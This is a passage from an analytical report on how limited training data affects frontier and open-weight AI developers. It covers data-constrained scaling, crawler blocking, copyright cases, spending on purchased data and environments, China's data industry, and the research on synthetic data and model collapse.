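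An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one of its members, but distillation can remove most of the extra compute. The researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In another test, they gave a small Llama model extra training in mathematics. The averaged predictions of eight copies, each trained for several passes over 4 billion tokens, were slightly better than those of one model trained for a single pass over 73 billion tokens.

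Two groups extended this work in 2026. In June, Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model on two versions of each text, one as written and one with random words blanked out. The blanks make it harder for the model to rely on memorized details. With 200 to 400 million tokens of text and strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but took roughly twice the compute per step.

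Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. DeepMind's formula can't represent this because it adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited text. If the same is true at the frontier, a leader that is short of text gains even less from enlarging its model than in the capped-data example.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) gives rules for choosing the settings for a large run from smaller ones. Without such rules, a developer would have to find the right weight decay by trial and error at full size, which nobody can afford when a run costs millions of dollars. In tests on 100 million tokens of text, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 with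 the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. As the compute budget grows, the new recipe first calls for larger models and more passes over the text, then puts most of the extra compute into adding models to the ensemble.

All these experiments are very small. The largest dataset Kim and colleagues used to train models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, and V4-Pro's was about 20,000 times larger. They found roughly the same saving at all four dataset sizes they tried in pretraining and expect it to persist at larger sizes, but the largest they tried was only eight times the smallest.

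### Who can afford to save text

These methods are public, and at least some of the researchers have released their code, so open developers can use them as soon as anyone else. It is less clear whether they can afford the compute. If each member of the best Stanford ensemble made eight passes over the text, as the best single model of that size did, the ensemble took 5,600 times as much compute as one pass with a model of the recommended size. A developer with unlimited text could use that much extra compute to train on 75 times as much text. The ensemble got the benefit of only 3.75 times as much, so the method makes sense only for a developer with many spare chips and no more text.

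No developer is in that position with web text as a whole. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a second model becomes a better use of compute than a larger one or more passes:

C ≈ 14,000 × U^1.9

For 30 trillion tokens of text, this rule gives about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, or 600 times the budget of a 10^27 FLOP training run. For a trillion tokens, it gives 9 × 10^26 FLOP. These are very long extrapolations, because the rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens. But they suggest that ensembles will first be useful for small collections on subjects where text is scarce, and that leaders will be able to use ensembles on larger collections than followers can.

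Simply repeating text takes much less compute and could matter sooner, though mostly to the leaders, as in the capped-data example. A follower with about 10^25 FLOP can still find enough new text for one pass, so it has little need to repeat any.

Better selection of text helps followers most. Someone has to pay for the experiments that show which text is worth keeping, but anyone can then use the finished collection, as Motif did with Nvidia's. Every collection that Patel and Han tested was public, so the twelvefold gain was available to any open developer. The leaders may have better private collections, and they can test more ways of filtering. AI systems could widen that advantage, because they could try out many filters and train a small model on each result largely by themselves.

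Public text is therefore unlikely to hold open developers back during the next year or so. A follower that trained the way DeepSeek does and increased its compute fourfold a year from V4-Pro's level would need twice as much text each year, and would reach the limit of 300 trillion tokens around the middle of 2029. If the number of tokens per parameter also kept growing 3.1 times a year, the follower would reach the limit at the beginning of 2028. A leader with ten times the compute would reach it during 2027 in either case. If the true stock is nearer 100 trillion tokens, such a leader has already reached the limit, and the follower would reach it about a year to a year and a half after V4-Pro's release in April 2026.

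Those dates assume that a developer can collect all the public text there is, which is becoming less realistic as more websites block crawlers.

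## Who can buy the data that is not freely available

Until about 2023, developers could copy almost any public web page without asking. A website's owner can refuse through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) that the owner wants to keep out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative tracked these files for the sites whose text makes up C4, a cleaned collection of web text that many developers have trained on. Within a year, owners had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

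A crawler can ignore the file, so some owners use services that identify and block crawlers. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a scheme, still in closed testing, that sends crawlers a price instead of the page. Owners can also allow a search engine's crawler and block one that collects training text. One academic publisher lets AI research tools look things up in selected books but has not granted the right to train on those books.

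Blocking probably hurts open developers more than the leaders. OpenMined found that over 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on Common Crawl. When a site blocks that archive's crawler, everyone who depends on the archive loses the site's new pages. The large companies run their own crawlers and can offer to pay for access. But the loss is smaller than the percentages suggest, because pages copied before the blocks are still in the archive, and Lorica cites a Pew study in which more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed significant signs of AI authorship. Open developers mainly lose recent writing by people, such as news and forum discussions.

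### What the courts allow

American copyright cases about AI training depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, and compared the training to teaching people to write. But he also ruled that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading about 7 million pirated books, according to TMTPost's *AI Companies Are Buying Up Old Books in Bulk*. Two days later another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but wrote that authors who could show damage to the market for their books would often win. Neither ruling binds other courts. In July 2026 the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the books used to train Gemini.

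The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the legal term for analysing large amounts of material by computer. Copyright owners can opt out, except when a university or similar body does the mining for scientific research. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The act exempts open-source developers from some other paperwork, but they must still meet these two requirements.

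Open developers face a legal risk that proprietary ones largely avoid, because the weights they publish might count as copies of the training text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model from Stability AI was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training images. Both were first-instance decisions. If the Munich view prevails, a developer who publishes weights could be distributing copyrighted works to everyone who downloads them.

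### Books, news and forums

Anthropic has obtained both second-hand and pirated books, at very different costs. In a secret programme called Project Panama, it spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on millions of second-hand books. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the remains for recycling. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Licences can be much cheaper. Oli Huggins of the publisher Packt says AI companies typically offer about $10 a book for permanent training rights, which Huggins considers far too little.

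Other developers are now buying books in bulk too. According to TMTPost, a 404 Media investigation found AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time through a broker, with no preference for subject and little concern about price. Books printed before 2022 have the advantage of containing no chatbot-written text.

Scanning books adds little text. If an average book has 100,000 tokens, two million books have 200 billion, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The reason to buy books must therefore be their quality. Most of the well-funded Chinese laboratories could afford them at these prices. Alsup's ruling covered scans that Anthropic kept to itself, so a developer can probably release weights trained on scanned books, but not the scans. This is a problem for non-profit developers who publish their training data.

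News and forum licences cost more. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and The Wall Street Journal reported that May that OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million. Part of the money pays for fresh material to show in answers, so these prices cover more than training. Google's access to Reddit was not exclusive, since Reddit signed an agreement with OpenAI three months later.

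A fixed fee can exclude small developers even when the licence is open to all. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The fee Google pays Reddit would be about 0.15% of that. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Olmo, won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025 to build open models over five years. That is about $30 million a year for all the work, half of what Google pays Reddit.

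Few of these contracts are public, so outsiders can't tell how many allow a buyer to release weights trained on the text. A publisher has reason to be wary of allowing this, since it can decline to renew a contract with OpenAI but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Expert work and training environments

Developers also commission new data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how Mercor, an American supplier, built one set of tests for AI agents. It brought in 256 professionals with almost 13 years' experience on average, among them former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. They spent five to ten days building imaginary firms, with internal files and working software.

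Huxiu's *The Ferocious AI Data Companies* (2026) explains why such work is expensive. In one kind of task, a manager asks for help arranging a trip to Shanghai to meet someone but doesn't name the person. The model has to identify the person from old messages, check the calendar and make the bookings. The supplier must build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does and reset before the next attempt. Experts then write the marking scheme, which for some tasks has more than a hundred conditions. Some suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make the simulations realistic.

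A convincing copy of a workplace chat program like Slack costs about $300,000, according to Epoch AI figures that Dagher cites. In China, a record of a user working through a task sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $450), and a full record of a complex job sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). One training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples could make a model quite strong in some specialized fields. At $150 to $450 each, 10,000 examples would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million, and 100,000 would cost $15 million to $45 million. A well-funded start-up can pay that for a few fields, but not for every profession.

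There is some evidence that buying training tasks improves open-weight models, though it comes from Mercor, a company that sells them. Mercor had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks and used them to post-train an open-weight Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

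Bad tasks can make a model worse, so buyers also pay to have tasks checked. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, and found serious faults in 59% of them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and concluded that the main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more, and that managing experts was harder than finding them.

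### What developers spend

No leading developer publishes its data budget. The best available figures come from investors' documents, journalists and industry gossip, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | Data from outside suppliers | About $7 billion a year |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning environments, as discussed in September 2025 | Over $1 billion in a year |
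| Six largest Chinese laboratories | Services from American data companies | About $500 million a year in total |
| Chinese developers | Core high-end data | $150 million to $300 million in total |
| Allen Institute for AI | Its whole open-model project | About $30 million a year |

The first figure comes from Depue, and the second from a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. The $500 million figure is third-hand. EconoTimes took it from Forbes, which was told it by two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also conflicts with the lower estimate, from Huxiu's *The Hidden World of Large-Model Data* (2026). Forbes' figure covers all kinds of data labelling, which may explain part of the difference.

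Figures for two suppliers don't settle how much Chinese laboratories spend on data. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, citing Forbes, puts Chinese laboratories' share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, and their spending at AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, at $50 million or more. Applied to the whole half-year, a 2% share of Mercor's revenue would be about $12 million. If the six laboratories really spend $500 million, most of it must go to other companies.

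If that figure is right, the average is about $83 million per laboratory, a twelfth of what Anthropic considered spending on environments alone. The disadvantage in data spending is therefore probably about as large as the one in compute. It may be larger for Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, since much richer companies such as ByteDance and Tencent raise the average. The followers also have less income. All of China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (ChinaTechNews, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn as labs earn less*, 2026). Anthropic alone has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

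But spending on outside data is a poor guide to which open developer does best. A supplier told Huxiu that Moonshot rarely buys data, that MiniMax has only recently set up a purchasing process, and that DeepSeek now employs people specifically to buy data. If this is right, Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model, is one of the smaller buyers. SemiAnalysis, however, wrote in January that the American company Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

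Both accounts could be true if Moonshot buys a little data and chooses it well. Chinese laboratories also do much of the data work themselves. People familiar with DeepSeek told Huxiu that about nine in ten of its researchers work on data. Estimates of what the company buys don't include their time, which costs less than it would in San Francisco.

### Whether money buys exclusivity

Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huxiu that suppliers design some datasets with a single laboratory for its exclusive use and can sell others to several customers. Dagher reports that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A supplier would charge roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same environment to four or five customers, which suggests that most buyers still settle for non-exclusive ones.

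Followers that buy a shared dataset pay a fraction of the exclusive price and may also save some of the time they would spend testing training methods, as Forbes reported. Four American companies hold over 75% of the market by one industry count, so the leaders and their Chinese rivals often buy from the same suppliers. A supplier can use what it learns about building good tasks for one customer to improve its work for the next, even if it never resells a task.

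The founders of Scale AI and Micro1, two of Mercor's competitors, criticized the company for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Kulikova's *AI Billionaires Fall Out over Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The company still plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

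Theft can also end exclusive access to data. Attackers breached the data supplier Mercor in March 2026, and Huxiu reports that four terabytes leaked. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to the whole American advantage in specialized data, because a few suppliers hold material from several leading laboratories.

Suppliers of environments don't seem to prevent customers from releasing weights. Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 are open-weight, so if SemiAnalysis is right about Surge, Surge's terms allowed the release of those weights. An environment is also easier to license for an open-weight model than a newspaper archive, because the model learns mainly from its own attempts and its weights are less likely to contain long passages that belong to the supplier.

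Governments could do more to separate the two groups than contracts have. Dagher proposes that the United States ban sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers and make suppliers check who owns their other customers. The Justice Department already restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule excludes most training data. The proposed ban would be easier to enforce than restrictions on distillation, because a data supplier has a handful of large customers instead of millions of small ones. China may also impose its own limits. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the transfer of key training data abroad.

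If such a ban worked, the followers would lose their best suppliers at a time when safeguards are making distillation harder. Non-profit developers in the West would still be allowed to buy the data, but they have the least money.

### What only a popular service can collect

When chatbot users rephrase a question, correct a mistake or abandon a task, they show the chatbot's maker where the model fails. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. OpenMined describes how OpenAI and others have since sought more of this data, such as by launching web browsers that could record searches, clicks and shopping decisions. But by default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on data from many of their business customers.

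An open developer that runs a popular service, as Moonshot does, can collect such data too, and any developer can buy a substitute. The founder of a profitable Chinese AI application told Huxiu about asking a friend at DeepSeek for advice about models. The friend suggested that the founder stop making products and instead sell data, for which buyers were offering tempting prices.

Bought data can't replace the data from a service with hundreds of millions of users. At $150 to $450 each, a million records of people at work would cost $150 million to $450 million, at least as much as the low estimate for all of China's high-end data. But even a company with that many users may need to buy data. ByteDance collects interactions from Douyin, TikTok and its chatbot Doubao, yet it has turned to large purchases of outside data over the past year and a half, according to Huxiu's *The Most Powerful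 People in Chinese AI Data* (2026). One reason is that it now needs records of how people carry out work, which a video app doesn't produce. Another is its policy of not distilling rivals' models.

### China's own supply

Some Chinese experts think data could limit the country's AI as much as chips do. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites W3Techs figures showing that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English. WeChat and Douyin hold a great deal more Chinese content, but their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, do not share it with outside developers. This gives them an advantage over Moonshot and DeepSeek.

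The claim is true of Chinese text but has little bearing on Chinese models, which also train on English and code. A shortage of Chinese text should mainly affect knowledge of Chinese law, medicine and culture, where American companies are short of text too. None of the measurements of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones suggests that language is the cause.

China's weak data industry is probably a bigger handicap. Huxiu traced one order for 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in law, medicine and programming. A leading Beijing developer paid a contractor 50 yuan ($7.50) per pair. The contractor kept about 40% and passed the job to a provincial firm for 30 yuan per pair, and that firm split it among agents for 12 to 15 yuan. The students who wrote the answers got 1.5 to 3 yuan, less than half a dollar. The developer would check only 3 to 5% of the answers, so the contractors did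 the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts.

Buyers now train test models with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Investors are also funding better suppliers. In September UniPat, a company less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading the round. Huxiu blames the suppliers' late start on distillation, saying nobody had much reason to build networks of experts while Chinese developers could train on American models' answers for almost nothing.

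The Chinese government also plans to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance, according to a June 2026 announcement by the National Data Administration. If developers can use them freely or cheaply, open developers would gain the most, because they are the least able to buy such data privately. But records from factories and hospitals would help most with specialized industrial work, and are unlikely to help much with the coding and research tasks on which frontier developers now compete.

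### Whether weak copyright enforcement helps Chinese developers

Chinese developers have used pirated books too. In a 2024 paper on a model that handles images, DeepSeek reported processing 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. The library's operators wrote in January 2025 that they had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to the collection.

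Anthropic's settlement gives a rough idea of what that could have cost an American company. Anthropic downloaded about 7 million copies and paid for some 500,000 works, or 7%, because the settlement excluded duplicates and books without the necessary registration. If 7% of DeepSeek's 1.04 million books had qualified, the bill at $3,000 each would have been about $220 million. That is close to the low estimate for what all Chinese developers together spend on high-end data.

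So weak enforcement probably saves Chinese developers money, but the leading American developers have still been able to get books. Anthropic's payment was about 1% of the cash it now holds, and it can keep training on books that it buys and scans. Meta is accused of taking more than 267 terabytes of copyrighted material from pirate sites. Western non-profits are at the greatest disadvantage, because they can't ignore the law or afford a settlement. Those that publish their training data are also easy to sue. In 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group had Books3, an open collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, taken offline.

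Chinese developers may soon lose this freedom at home. Stan reports that Chinese publishers have begun to add bans on AI training to their works.

### Text and environments that anyone can use

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training only on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, program code, old books and government documents. They trained two models with seven billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute.

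This shows that openly licensed text can be as good as ordinary web text for training a small model, but not that there is enough of it for a large one. At about four bytes per token, eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes over that would be as useful as about 7.4 trillion new tokens, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Training the larger of the two models also took only about a hundredth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. For now, a developer who uses only openly licensed text can build a useful small model but not one near the frontier.

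Other free collections have looser standards and provide more of the data a developer needs. Nvidia's collection supplied most of the text for Motif 3. Nvidia has good reason to keep giving data away, because it makes its money from chips and every developer who trains on the data needs chips to do so.

People have also begun to share environments. Prime Intellect, an American start-up that wants to make the leaders' training methods available to everyone, runs a public hub where developers can publish environments and use each other's, as its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. The hub is more useful to a university, which could not pay for anything similar, than to Moonshot. But contributors have to maintain quality without the staff that Mercor employs to check its tasks.

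## Whether synthetic data helps the leaders or the followers

Language models generated some of the free text that followers now train on. Nvidia's published collections, for example, contain both web pages and machine-written versions of them. A developer who can't find or buy enough text can generate more with a model for far less than people would charge to write it. Whether that helps followers catch up depends on what the synthetic text adds to existing text and on who can make it.

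### Where the information comes from

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. All the facts come from the source page. In an example from Tramel's *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), the model rewords a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 but keeps the same figures. Nvidia had earlier rewritten only the best pages in Common Crawl, a web archive. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the company then rewrote pages of the next grade down, using five sets of instructions across 110 snapshots of the archive, and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

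A developer can also use a source text only as a starting point. Nvidia showed passages from advanced science texts to a large open-weight Qwen model and asked it for hard questions that a reader could answer without the passage. The same model then answered each question without seeing the passage. This produced 4.3 million worked examples, or about 32 billion tokens. The passage supplies the topic, but the generator (the model that writes the data) supplies the reasoning, most of the facts in the answer, and the mistakes.

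In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model write many solutions and use a program to throw out the wrong ones. The check adds information about which answers are right, which the model couldn't reliably provide itself. How much it adds depends on how thorough the check is. Nvidia tested its rewritten Python files for syntax errors, which catches some mistakes, but running a program against good tests catches many more.

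In reinforcement learning, the data are the model's own attempts. The new information comes from the environment, which returns the results of the model's actions, such as changing a line of code or booking the wrong flight. Developers can get more out of these attempts by adding teacher models. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and used them to guide Ultra token by token on its own attempts. Nvidia could do this without access to a rival's model.

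### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models get worse when they learn from other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each one, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on that dataset, a third on the second model's output, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued to write about architecture, but by the fifth generation the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

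Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model that reproduces every frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on sentences generated by an earlier model can't learn a fact that those sentences omit. Each generation draws a new sample, so more rare facts are lost each time.

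This decline depends on discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next one from scratch. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories.

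They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, noise from the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error as noise from the first. The total error therefore never exceeds 1.65 times its first value, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

One weakness of the language experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" stories. In a test that used real photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. The generated faces kept broad features but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

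In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, which explains some of the disagreement. They argue that the catastrophic versions depend on developers deleting their old data, which no leading laboratory does. But they take the loss of rare material seriously.

Developers have less control over machine-written pages that they unknowingly crawl. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies require a developer to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have correct answers to check it against. This is a problem for both leaders and followers, though anyone can still use Common Crawl snapshots that predate chatbots.

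### How much synthetic text is safe

Experiments since 2025 have mostly tested how much synthetic text to mix in. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. An early version of Nvidia's web collection had about the same share of synthetic text, with 1.9 trillion tokens out of 6.3 trillion.

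Other studies have had different results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Hugging Face, found gains at every share from 10 to 90%, with the best results between 60 and 80%. The choice of test may explain much of the difference. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions. Rewriting a page as questions and answers could help more on that kind of benchmark.

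The studies' findings on model size also conflict. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) finds that larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, tolerate about twice the share of synthetic text that smaller ones do. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share less well. Neither result provides much evidence about a model trained on 33 trillion tokens.

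### What rewriting adds

Niklaus and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of methods for rewriting web text as training data. For each method, a small model rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of good web text. The researchers mixed the output with an equal amount of ordinary web text, trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the 21 billion tokens, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM, the best ordinary collection they tested, averaged 13.8. The average was 15.3 when the rewritten half consisted of mathematics problems, 14.8 with tables, 14.5 with lists of frequently asked questions, and 14.3 with tutorials. Plain paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1.

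Models trained on the rewritten text did much better at reading comprehension and factual questions but slightly worse at everyday common sense. They seem to pick up common sense from ordinary writing. The researchers warn that some of the gain may come from text that looks like the tests.

Rewriting can also salvage text that developers would otherwise discard. Replacing half of a high-quality collection with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. If that holds for larger models, there is more useful text than strict filtering leaves.

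Synthetic data may also be a better way to stretch good text than training on the same text repeatedly. Tramel, a researcher at Nvidia, says that repetition starts to hurt mixture-of-experts models after about two passes, sooner than the four that Muennighoff and colleagues found for ordinary models. Each block of weights is trained on only a small part of the text, so repeated passages are easier to memorize. Tramel cites Moonshot's finding for Kimi K2 that training on ten different rewritings once each was at least as good as training on one rewriting ten times.

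Where good text is plentiful, rewriting it may add nothing. The developers of Steerling-8B compared real pages, question-and-answer versions of the same pages, and a mixture, in further training runs of 10 billion tokens each. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively.

### Models trained only on synthetic text

Pleias, a French start-up, has tried to train models without web text. It used fine-tuned models to generate SYNTH, a dataset of about 80 billion tokens, from a small seed corpus of mostly Wikipedia articles, then trained small models on SYNTH alone. Niklaus and colleagues report that generating the dataset took about 4,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at the rental prices Tramel uses.

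In their comparison, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 10.0, better than one trained on low-quality web pages (8.8) but well behind one trained on DCLM (13.8). The test may be unfair to SYNTH because the researchers scored models on how they completed a text, while SYNTH consists largely of questions with worked reasoning. But other experiments had similar results. In the same study, models trained only on machine-written tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text was ordinary. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on machine-written textbooks were notably worse at predicting ordinary text, much as the theory of collapse predicts.

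A company with a small budget can make a compact, usable model from synthetic text, but nobody has shown that this works near the frontier. Tramel argues that it can't, because nobody can list everything a large model should learn, including the obscure facts that the web already contains.

Some researchers have gone further and trained models first on data that contains no language, such as long strings of matched brackets or the changing patterns of simulated grids. A program can produce unlimited amounts of such data. The researchers hoped that a model would learn general skills from it, such as keeping track of nested structure, and then need less text. If that worked, a shortage of text would matter much less to everyone.

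In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (October 2026) found that training on artificial data before real text was never worth the compute. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, rereading it gave a lower loss than using part of the compute on any of the artificial data. They first reproduced an earlier study's 5.4% improvement, but it vanished when they chose better starting values for the model's weights. Adding artificial data to a full run on real text did help with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they moved on to language. These results don't count against synthetic data made by rewriting real text.

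### How strong the generator has to be

Better models don't seem to produce much better training text when they rewrite existing pages. If they did, the companies with the best models would have a lasting advantage. Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models of five sizes turn the same pages into mathematics problems, then trained new models on those problems.

| Size of the model that did the rewriting | Score of a new 1.2-billion-parameter model | Score of a new 6.2-billion-parameter model |
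|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 |

Above a billion parameters, the differences between generators are small and follow no pattern. Kang and colleagues put the threshold higher because an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but they found no further gain at 70 billion. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports gains of 3.3 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter generator and 3.7 with an 8-billion one.

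Following instructions closely can even be a drawback in a model that generates training data. Niklaus and colleagues found that a Qwen model followed their instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of about the same size, followed instructions less closely and left many solutions unfinished, but models trained on its more varied text performed better.

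A small generator is enough because it only has to reformat what the page already contains. A model can therefore surpass the one that wrote its training text, as DatologyAI's chief executive, Ari Morcos, argues in AI Engineer's *Data Quality Is the Compute Multiplier* (2026). Models may not need a stronger teacher at all. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned more from a small set of documents after rewriting it themselves. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, likewise found that a model with a fixed amount of human text could improve its pretraining with text it generated itself.

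The generator's strength should matter more when it has to answer from its own knowledge. Nvidia's choices fit this, since it used a Qwen model with only 3 billion active parameters to rewrite web pages and one with 22 billion for the hard science questions. But there is still no controlled comparison, like the one in the table, of generators answering from their own knowledge.

Synthetic reasoning examples can be valuable training data. Tramel describes a test in which Nvidia researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with reasoning examples making up 20% of the mixture. It averaged 49.9% on programming tests, compared with 40.9% for a model trained without those examples. The advantage grew during later training, and after reinforcement learning the first model scored 32% on a harder programming test, while the second scored 13%. Followers can generate good reasoning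 examples too, since DeepSeek and Qwen models reason well and anyone can run them.

### Mathematics, code and everything else

A model can outperform the one that generated its training data if an outside check filters that data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports a numerical experiment in which a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though it had 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from. Selecting the better answers reversed this result, even when the selection wasn't very accurate. The new model overtook the generator when selection accuracy reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random choice and 1 is perfect.

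The checker also limits how much a model can gain from synthetic data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a checker removed bad images, the final digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 originals. Without a checker, they became unrecognizable. But the paper's mathematical analysis, which uses a simpler model, shows that repeated retraining pulls a model towards the checker's own standard, so if that standard is biased, the gains stop and may reverse.

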